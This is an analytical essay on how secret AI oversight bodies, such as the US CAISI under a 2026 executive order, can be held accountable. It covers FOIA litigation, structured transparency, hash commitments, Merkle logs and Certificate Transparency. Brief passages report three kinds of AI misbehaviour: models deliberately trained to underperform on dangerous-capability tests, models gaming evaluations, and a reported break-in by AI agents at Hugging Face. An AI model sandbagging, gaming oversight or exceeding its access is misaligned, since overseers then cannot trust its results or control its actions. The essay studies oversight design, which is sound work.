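# Checking a secret AI oversight body without seeing its secrets

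## Why AI oversight is kept secret and what the public then cannot check

An AI oversight body is an authority that tests advanced AI models, or inspects the companies that build them, and keeps part of its evidence secret. Two examples are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. If states ever agree to limit AI development, the inspectors who check compliance will also be an oversight body, and they will have to guard the secrets of several rival governments.

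Typically, a developer gives the body's staff access to a model, often before release. The staff test whether it can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. They pass the results to the developer and to other officials, and somebody decides whether anything has to change. In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The government signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

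Officials usually tell the public only that they examined the model and whether they were satisfied, without releasing the evidence.

### Four reasons for secrecy

A test loses its value once developers know the questions. The usual concern is that test items end up in a model's training data, so the model recalls the answers and its score is inflated. When the test measures dangerous capabilities, developers have an incentive to lower the score instead. A developer who knew which hacking tasks the government uses could train a model to fail those tasks while keeping the underlying skill. This is presumably why the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent institute, built its new testing platform around what Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, calls "exclusive data".

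Results can also be dangerous in themselves, some much more than others. In July 2026 the British and American testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Chinese model. It charts how often various models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Readers can use these success rates to judge how worried to be, and at worst an attacker could use them to choose a model. A transcript of one successful run would show an attacker how to carry out the attack.

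Secrecy also protects developers' trade secrets. An unreleased model is among the most valuable things a developer owns, and a tester may also learn about its design, weaknesses and intended customers. Where testing is voluntary, a developer could respond to a single leak by ending the tester's access.

The last reason for secrecy is to protect intelligence. When a spy agency helps write the tests, they may reflect what it knows about attack methods and foreign systems, and publishing them would reveal that knowledge. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican who wants more of the government's AI testing in the open, still accepts this part of the argument. He praises the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA) and warns of adversaries stealing American technology.

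These are all good reasons to keep some information secret. It is harder to say how much information they justify withholding, and it depends on what outsiders need it for.

### What accountability requires

In a 2007 article, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which "accountability" can mean almost anything people like in a government.

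Publishing information helps an agency explain itself, but accountability also requires someone who can question the agency and impose consequences. An agency can post hundreds of pages without ever answering a question about them, and a reader who spots something wrong may have no way to get anyone penalized. A judge who reads secret files in private and can order a remedy is holding the agency to account, even though the public never sees the files. Accountability is therefore possible under secrecy, but some forum has to get enough information to ask sensible questions, and in the United States in 2026 such a forum was hard to find.

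### The order of 2 June and the framework nobody published

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its provisions on testing new models are all in section 3, which gave the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a right to be consulted.

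One task was to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination and must consult several other officials. The agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. In the order's wording, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. Press accounts often describe them as coming before public release, which could be a good deal later.

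Three features of the order matter for accountability. Under section 3(c), it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. Under section 5(c), it creates no right enforceable in court, so neither a developer with a grievance nor a citizen who thinks officials skipped a step can sue under it. Section 3 contains no duty to report to Congress or the public.

The order also uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes the threshold as classified too, but notes that the order does not label the framework classified and that policymakers had expected to see it. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. The official would not discuss its contents, and added that even if materials were unclassified, the White House would not necessarily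 "broadcast them to everyone".

The next day officials briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Three sources told Axios that the White House had no plans to show the document to anyone else (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). That left researchers, allied governments and uninvited companies to guess at its contents. Semafor pointed out how awkward it is for a company to have to decide whether to opt in to terms it has not read. According to a leaked detail reported by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the framework exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

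The scheme is voluntary, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer would have in mind that the government had already restricted some models. In June, Forlini writes, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security. Defenders can still fairly argue that terms nobody has to accept are closer to a contract than to a law, and that the public has a weaker claim to read them. Supporters also see the order as a light touch. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes it as giving the government an "early look" at security risks with no licensing regime.

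### The coalition letter and the lawsuit

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. The letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others, has an unusually broad range of signatories, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute as well as the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. The signatories want the government to publish the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", but concede that it may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

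Their reasons go beyond public trust. They argue that a process that gives the government first access to new models also lets it restrict everyone else's access. Rules that only the largest companies can read may favour those companies and entrench their products. Congress also cannot write sensible AI law without knowing what the executive branch is already doing. The worry about smaller open-source labs looks weaker if the leaked exemption is real, but those labs cannot confirm that it is.

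Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a request on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to nine exemptions. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Allen (2026) sets out the group's complaint in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group says the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them, without disclosing its legal basis. It also says this administration has a record of using regulatory power to reward and punish firms.

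The government's first response to Protect Democracy's request came quickly, with 132 pages handed over by mid-September. Marcus (2026) reviewed them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and found nearly all of the substance blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE (a government clearinghouse), the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

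In its answer, dated 30 October, the government said it would release none of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, which worked from the government's letter and the accompanying Vaughn index.

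A Vaughn index deals with an awkward feature of these lawsuits. Normally both sides can read the documents they are fighting over. In a FOIA case only the government can, so the requester has no way to argue that a particular page falls outside an exemption. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) the federal appeals court in Washington required agencies to itemise what they hold back. The resulting index describes each record without revealing its contents and gives the exemption that the agency relies on. The requester can then contest the entries one at a time, and the judge can ask to read the records in private. This index had 30 entries covering 60 pages:

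| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security, and the government warns in its letter of "grave damage" from disclosure. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government says the exemption applies because it drew the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 protects advice to the president, internal deliberation and communications with lawyers.

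Outsiders could still learn something from this bare list. The framework that the White House would not describe is seven pages long. Officials were clearing partners for early access to a covered model by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order and discussion involving the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and withheld those too.

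The government's grounds for secrecy vary in strength. The case for hiding the partner list seems solid, because the names are commercial information and a public list would show attackers which companies hold a powerful unreleased model. Protecting candid legal advice is also an old and respectable principle. Withholding the framework is harder to justify. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August unless someone classified the document later or the remark was imprecise. FOIA also requires agencies to release any parts they can reasonably separate from the secret ones, and the government says nothing in the 60 pages qualifies. Yet the framework implements three clauses of a published order, and it would be odd if no sentence in it repeated what the order already made public.

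Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. Even a ruling for Protect Democracy would not settle whether the testing is any good or whether officials applied the framework evenly, because a FOIA judge decides only whether an exemption fits a record.

### The testing centre goes quiet

CAISI used to publish at least some of its findings. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, including the stated worry that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models and sharing its results within the government. The Journal's sources said some officials thought the order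 had given CAISI's job to a new group.

The pause was not total. NIST released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. But on 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about reports that the latest evaluations of Chinese models left out findings on propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI plan had directed CAISI to study both subjects and to publish as appropriate. If the reports are right, fear of misuse cannot explain the omission, because findings about censorship would not help anyone build a weapon.

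Budd had already written to the White House on 26 June, asking it to let CAISI's research appear "to the extent possible". Members of both parties were therefore asking questions, which is one part of what Bovens expects of a forum, but their letters could not compel an answer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the centre's duties are also not set in law. This makes it easier for officials to redirect its work by instruction.

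By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an order to use "Super Intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. It had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days in April, and his successor resigned in July. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no longer published research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

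Critics told the AP they feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and more money, which it needs. Both could be true. An informal reporting line tends to leave little to examine later, which would make it hard for outsiders to prove interference or for honest officials to clear themselves.

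Even then, on 24 November, the centre asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives its user. Publishing general testing methods is useful, but it does not reveal what happened when the government tested a particular model.

### Secret results and secret rules

Much of the argument in 2026 failed to separate two kinds of secrecy. One is secrecy about results: the test questions, the transcripts and the weaknesses testers found. The other is secrecy about rules: which models the process covers, who decides, what happens if a model does badly, how officials choose who gets early access, and what law the process operates under.

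The four reasons for secrecy mostly justify withholding results. They also apply to a few of the rules. For example, publishing a precise capability threshold might help a developer keep a model just below it, and might show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. The reasons do not seem to justify hiding the steps of the procedure or the existence of an appeal. The coalition's letter makes roughly this distinction, as does the order, which classified the benchmark but not the framework.

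Secret rules also harm accountability more than secret results do. If the rules were public and every result secret, a congressional committee could still ask whether the NSA director made the required determination for a given model, whether the review kept to its time limit, and who signed off. A cleared intermediary (some proposals would have cleared research centres do the assessing) could read the file and report whether officials had followed the procedure. If the rules are secret too, the public has no standard for judging the answers, and learns almost nothing even when an official truthfully says that the government followed its framework.

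The public record through November 2026 does not show whether any covered model has done badly in the government's tests, whether two developers with similar models got the same treatment, or whether a finding changed on its way from the testers to the White House. Officials could answer all three questions without disclosing a test item or a customer's name.

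## Deciding which claims must be checkable, and by whom

To answer questions like those, an oversight body has to release one fact from a file and keep the rest secret. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, treat this as a general problem that many fields have met separately. In their sense, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules set in advance about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. A secret ballot does this for votes, and a bomb-sniffing dog does it for luggage, since the guard learns only whether a bag is safe.

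### Five components and what gets in their way

Trask and colleagues split the task into five components and compare each to part of posting a letter.

- Input privacy means handling information without seeing it, as a postal worker handles a sealed envelope. In a pilot in the summer of 2026, outside evaluators put confidential prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a protected part of a processor. The evaluators never saw the model's weights (its trained parameters) and Google never saw the prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.
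- Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work back from a result to the secrets behind it. A letter-writer gets it by leaving things out. An oversight body that published a separate score for each hacking skill would give away what its secret test measures.
- Input verification shows that information came from the right source, as a signature does. A developer could sign the exact version of the model it submits, so that a later swap would show.
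- Output verification shows that the processing was honest, like an unbroken wax seal. Testers would need it to prove that they graded a model's answers with the scoring program they had announced.
- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. The letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination. In the Gemini pilot nothing could run until both sides had approved it, and they agreed in advance who would receive the result, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains.

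Privacy and verification tend to conflict, because the more a body hides, the less reason anyone has to believe what it publishes. Trask and colleagues attribute this conflict to three obstacles.

The copy problem is that once people have information, little but law and conscience stops them from passing it on or misusing it. In AI oversight, the obvious example is a leaked test question. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that evaluators who send test prompts to a developer's servers have traditionally relied on contracts and the developer's promise not to log the prompts.

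The bundling problem is that a useful fact often comes attached to others. A driving licence proves someone's age but also shows everything else printed on the card. Similarly, the transcript of a successful attack proves that the attack worked but also shows how to carry it out.

The usual remedy for both is a trusted third party, who looks at everything and reports only what matters. This creates the recursive oversight problem: the third party now knows more than anyone else, and somebody has to watch it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies this partly by saying that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. A month earlier, when the access was still a promise, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*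 (Gyges, 2026) had argued that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. The evidence for closeness included METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that other critics attack some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. Complaints like these are about the evaluator, so METR cannot answer them by inspecting Anthropic more closely.

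Trask and colleagues are optimistic that cryptography can solve the problem, because an auditor could run a narrow test on data without seeing it. The Gemini pilot solved it only partly. MINT Research notes that Google's own services still signed and verified the report of which code was running, so the evaluators had to trust Google on that point.

In a later survey, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, added an "edit problem": the recipient of a file cannot tell whether the sender changed it first. A company could have one model audited and then sell a modified one. Their survey covers five uses of structured transparency:

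- letting outside researchers examine a private model
- proving that a model in use is the one that passed an audit
- monitoring a model's answers in sensitive settings, such as therapy apps, without reading the conversations
- sharing control of a model among several parties
- running "regulatory markets", in which different groups supply tests and developers run them on their own machines

They want all five to use common, open standards so that no single company owns the tools of oversight. In every case, the tools are meant to check developers and their models. Using them to check the overseer would require no new mathematics, but the overseer would have to be willing to be checked.

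Neither paper settles who should decide what the ideal flow of information is. Trask and colleagues set the question aside early because communities with different values will answer it differently. Near the end, they warn readers always to ask "ideal for whom". A system could show the White House every result and the public none, enforce its rules perfectly, and still count as structured transparency. So before anyone chooses a tool, someone has to decide which facts must be disclosed.

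### An invented authority and its five claims

The example authority is an invented oversight body with invented figures. In one year it tests 40 models, five from each of eight developers. Six score above a danger threshold, and the authority delays the release of two of them. It keeps the threshold secret because disclosing the tools of enforcement can make them easy to get round. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason for secrecy by regulators in general.

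At the end of the year the authority makes five claims:

1. It tested every model that developers submitted.
2. It did not move the threshold after seeing the results.
3. Six of the 40 models exceeded the threshold.
4. It favoured no developer.
5. The threshold is a sensible one.

Claims 1 and 2 are about records of what the authority filed and when. An outsider can check them by comparing the authority's file with a copy that someone else holds, or with a commitment, which is a code published earlier that fixes a document's content without revealing it. Claim 3 is about a calculation. Anyone with the scores and the threshold can redo the count, and if both must stay secret, the authority can still prove that it counted correctly. Claim 5 is a judgement. Someone qualified has to look at the evidence and say whether they agree, and a second expert may reach a different conclusion from the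 same evidence.

Claim 4 is all three at once. Software engineers face the same difficulty when a phone maker vouches for an update. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* gives an example that splits one assurance from the fictional PhoneCo into three claims. PhoneCo's security team can check that the file matches the release log and that no other update has the same version number. An outside security company checks that the update is free of malware.

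The first part of claim 4 is that all 40 models faced the same tests and the same threshold, which can be checked from records. The law article *Accountable Algorithms* calls this "procedural regularity", meaning that a body announces its rules and applies them consistently. The second part concerns the pattern of outcomes, which someone can calculate, though with numbers this small the answer may not mean much. Suppose three of the six dangerous models came from one developer and three from another, and both delayed models belonged to the same developer. Chance alone would produce this suspicious-looking pattern 40% of the time, because 6 of the 15 possible pairs of models come from a single developer. The last part is whether the authority had good reasons for delaying those two models and letting the other four go ahead, which only someone who has read the file can judge.

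### Naming the audience and the adversary

The *Claimant Model*, from the documentation for the public-log software Trillian, offers a method for working out who should check which claims. It has four roles. A claimant makes a claim, a believer acts on it, a verifier can find out whether it is true, and an arbiter responds if it is false. One actor can play several roles, and a role can need several actors. The claim must also be falsifiable. "Our testing is rigorous" fails this requirement because nobody could say what would prove it wrong.

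The model was built for systems like web security. When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a certificate from a company that vouches for the site's identity. Only the site's owner knows whether they asked for that certificate. The risk arises because the party relying on the claim is not the one that can verify it. If a company issues false certificates, the browser's maker can stop trusting it.

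Developers could help check the example authority's claim 1, much as website owners can check for false certificates. Each developer knows which five models it submitted and could object if one were missing from the list of tests. But a false certificate harms the website's owner, who therefore has good reason to complain, whereas a developer may be glad if its riskiest model escapes testing. Developers' reports are therefore useful for catching tests the authority omitted through carelessness, but nearly useless for catching those it omitted as a favour to a developer.

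The designer should name an adversary for each claim as well as an audience. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* lists reasons a claimant might make a false claim: software bugs and human error, greed, a disloyal insider, outside pressure, and a break-in. An oversight body faces all of them, and political pressure probably deserves more weight than in software.

| Claim | Kind | Who relies on it | Who could check it | Adversary to plan for |
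|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every submitted model tested | Record | Legislature, public | Developers, plus someone with no stake in a skipped test | Careless staff; an official doing a favour |
| 2. Threshold not moved | Record | Developers, legislature | Anyone who kept the earlier commitment | A superior who wants a certain model to pass |
| 3. Six of 40 exceeded it | Calculation | Public, other governments | Anyone who can redo the count or check a proof of it | Officials who want the risk to look smaller or larger |
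| 4. No developer favoured | All three | Rival developers | A cleared intermediary with the whole file | A developer with political friends |
| 5. Threshold is sensible | Judgement | Everyone | Independent experts who can see the evidence | Honest error; experts who all think alike |

People can reasonably disagree about the last column. *Transparency Metadata Interchange Format (TMIF)* (Laurie, 2026), a draft internet standard, addresses this by separating the description of how a system achieves transparency from the assessment of threats. A foreign government and a domestic newspaper could then read the same description with different adversaries in mind.

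A believer can act on a claim first and let the verifier catch lies later, or wait until someone has checked it. Acting first is good enough for an annual report, but it is a poor way to decide whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon, because finding the error afterwards would not undo the release. Every row of the table also needs an arbiter, roughly what Bovens calls a forum.

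### The input problem

Suppose a tester at the example authority sets up one test badly, and a dangerous model scores below the threshold. The authority files the score, publishes a commitment to it, counts the models above the threshold and proves that it counted correctly. Every check succeeds, but the published number is six when the true number is seven. A dishonest tester could produce the same result on purpose, and so could a developer that trained its model to do badly on the test.

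The input problem is that cryptography can show that records are consistent with one another but not that they match what happened, a limit that designers of such systems acknowledge. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents a system that lets a developer prove, without showing the model or the data, that it trained the model honestly on a fixed set of data and that an audit of the model was computed correctly. The system stops the developer from cheating in the computation but does not protect against data corrupted beforehand. Proofs about models also typically cover a property such as accuracy or fairness "on a given test dataset" (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026), and somebody has to choose that dataset.

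A dishonest oversight body could evade a check by claiming to have lost its records. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes a scheme in which each party commits to its data before a joint calculation, so that a later check can reveal any change. A party that fears the check can claim to have lost the original data, which cannot be recovered from the calculation. An oversight body would therefore need a rule that a lost file counts as a failed check.

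The problem is smaller when someone else watched the record being made. A developer can keep its own signed copy of what it submitted, or a second tester can repeat some of the work. But repeating a few tests gives only modest protection. If one of the 40 tests is bad, an inspector who reruns five at random has a one-in-eight chance of catching it.

### When the claim is too loose to check

All this assumes there is a definite claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that on the most serious risks there usually isn't one. Cotra helped write METR's report on the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try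 to undermine human control, and good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them.

Cotra would put evidence first. Outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risk, look for inventive ways to test them, and publish as much of their findings as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share in private. Scientists who do not profit from faster development could join the debate over standards. Readers could judge the investigators, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR's own report left out its prompts and code. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but would depend much less on their judgement.

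The best reply, *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), predates her essay by eight months. They separate verification, which confirms a specific claim such as how much computing power went into training, from evaluation, which measures a system or company against a standard. An audit does both, and the auditor should be free to set the measures. A vague claim is then no great obstacle, because the auditor doesn't have to start from it. They also doubt that publication is enough, since many of the details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit proves. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest, auditors can rule out serious deception by the company. In January they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

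There is some evidence that people can turn vague claims into checkable ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned eight broad promises that companies made in 2023 into a detailed rubric and used it to score the companies' public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. In October 2026, METR published separate reviews of single sections of Anthropic's August risk report, which is easier than judging the whole company.

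Still, the reply only partly answers Cotra. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing needs meaningful standards, and she complains that nobody has them yet for loss of control. A scoring scheme also moves the judgement to whoever writes it. Her argument seems right about the risks that scientists understand least, and much weaker against narrow claims about what an institution did.

The example authority's first three claims and the part of claim 4 about equal treatment are narrow enough to escape her objection, but claim 5 is not. The authority could replace claim 5 with a firmer one, such as that four of five outside experts saw the tests and would have set the threshold at the same level or higher. Outsiders could check that, but it is a claim about what the experts thought, and all five could be wrong.

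## Fixing the record: commitments and append-only logs

To check that the example authority kept the same danger threshold all year, an outsider needs to know what the threshold was in January. The authority keeps it secret, and a figure disclosed in December could have been chosen in November. A commitment lets the authority publicly fix the figure at the start of the year without revealing it, then reveal it later or only to an auditor.

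### Hashes, salts and signatures

Commitments rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to find two files that share a hash.

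If the threshold is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the authority publishes only the threshold's hash, a developer could hash all 101 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. A decision would be even easier to guess, since it can only be "release" or "delay". The authority therefore attaches a salt, which is a long random number, to the document before hashing it. An outsider would then have to guess the salt as well, which is practically impossible if it has 256 random bits. The authority "opens" the commitment by handing over the document and the salt, and the checker recomputes the hash. Each document needs a fresh salt, because otherwise two identical decisions would have identical hashes.

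The authority adds a digital signature to the commitment using a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one, so a developer who keeps a signed commitment can prove that the authority issued it.

A dishonest authority could still publish commitments to thresholds of 50, 60 and 70 in January, then in December open whichever one suited it. The commitment it opened would be genuine. To rule this out, outsiders need an append-only log, which lets them see every commitment the authority made, in order, and be sure that none has disappeared.

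### Building the log

A short log could be a public list of hashes that anyone can copy. For longer logs, engineers use a Merkle tree, which condenses the whole list into a single hash.

Take a log with four entries. The authority hashes each entry to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h1-2, then does the same with h3 and h4. Finally it hashes h1-2 and h3-4 together to get h1-4. This top hash is the root, and the authority signs and publishes it. Altering any entry would change every hash above it, including the root. After three more entries, the tree looks like this:

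```
                    root
               /            \
          h1-4                h5-7
         /    \              /    \
     h1-2      h3-4      h5-6      |
     /  \      /  \      /  \      |
   h1    h2  h3    h4  h5    h6    h7
```

Suppose the third entry records a developer's submission, and the developer wants to be sure the log contains it. The authority sends an inclusion proof containing the hashes the developer lacks, which are h4, h1-2 and h5-7. The developer hashes its own copy of the entry to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h3-4, combines h3-4 with h1-2 to get h1-4, and combines h1-4 with h5-7 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log.

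Doubling the length of a log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the later of two specifications for logs of web certificates, specifies splitting the list at the largest power of two below its length. A log of 40 entries, one for each model the example authority tested, splits into 32 and 8. An inclusion proof takes six hashes for any of the first 32 entries and four for any of the last eight.

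A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains all of an earlier one. Someone who saved the root when there were four entries already has h1-4. The authority sends h5-7, and hashing the two together must produce the new root. The result would not match if the authority had changed or deleted one of the first four entries.

When the earlier length is not a power of two, the proof is longer. Suppose a parliamentary clerk saves the authority's root in June, when the log has 20 entries, and returns in December, when it has 40. Two of the proof's five hashes rebuild the June root, and all five rebuild the December root. The clerk needs no clearance to check the proof and learns nothing about any model.

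### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these ideas began in the summer of 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer. Browsers trust certificates from dozens of issuers, and at the time any one of them could vouch for any website without the owner knowing.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch government. The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of, and by the end of the month thought it had contained the damage. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which attackers used for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar kept quiet until one of those users posted on a forum about a browser warning, according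 to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011).

The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. DigiNotar had generally stored its log files on the same servers that the intruder had taken over. The investigators found evidence of tampering, so the absence of a suspicious entry did not prove that nothing had happened. An oversight body that keeps the only copy of its own log would have much the same problem, though the person with a motive to change the log might be the body's director instead of an intruder.

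Certificate Transparency was the response. Google launched the first log in March 2013, and the first specification, RFC 6962, followed in June, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*. The system works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends a preliminary version to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp. In the original design this is the operator's promise to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
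3. The issuer puts the timestamps in the certificate, and the website shows it to visitors' browsers.
4. The browser rejects a certificate without enough timestamps. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one, from at least two log operators.
5. Monitors read the logs and look for certificates that a site's owner did not request. Anyone can run a monitor or pay someone else to.

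The log makes a false certificate visible to the people who can recognise it as false, though an issuer can still make one. Keeping the certificate out of the logs makes it useless, because the browser refuses it in step 4. Chrome applied this rule to all new certificates from May 2018, and Apple followed in October.

The system had already caught Symantec, a large issuer, issuing certificates without authorisation. On 14 September 2015 one of its brands issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google had found it in the logs. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec then audited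 itself again and found another 164, along with 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

Symantec's first count was therefore too low by a factor of more than a hundred. The error may have been an honest mistake, but without a record that Symantec did not control, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt the count. Google ordered Symantec to log all its new certificates and submit to an outside audit. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's old certificate system, and it did so in stages (described in Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*).

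### When nobody reads the log

A log helps only if someone looks at it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an issuer called Fina made twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. Cloudflare had not given permission and learned of the certificates only when outsiders got in touch, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The company found no evidence that anyone had abused them.

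Cloudflare runs logs and sells monitoring to others, so it was about as well placed as anyone to notice the rogue certificates. "We failed three times," the company said in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, it had too little filtering to cope with the number of certificates it manages, and it had not switched the alerts on for all its domains because they were so noisy.

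*SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems, points out that monitors can also miss entries because they cannot be sure a log has given them everything. It also notes that only browser makers can punish a bad issuer, which concentrates power in a few companies.

### Broken logs

Logs fail fairly often. *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, by Ayer, counts 23 failures since 2016, 16 of which permanently ended the log's use. Six logs issued timestamps for certificates they never added. Five added entries too late, five were down for days, and four published inconsistent roots. The causes are mostly ordinary, such as unsuitable databases and careless configuration, though Ayer attributes one failure to a security breach and two to cosmic rays.

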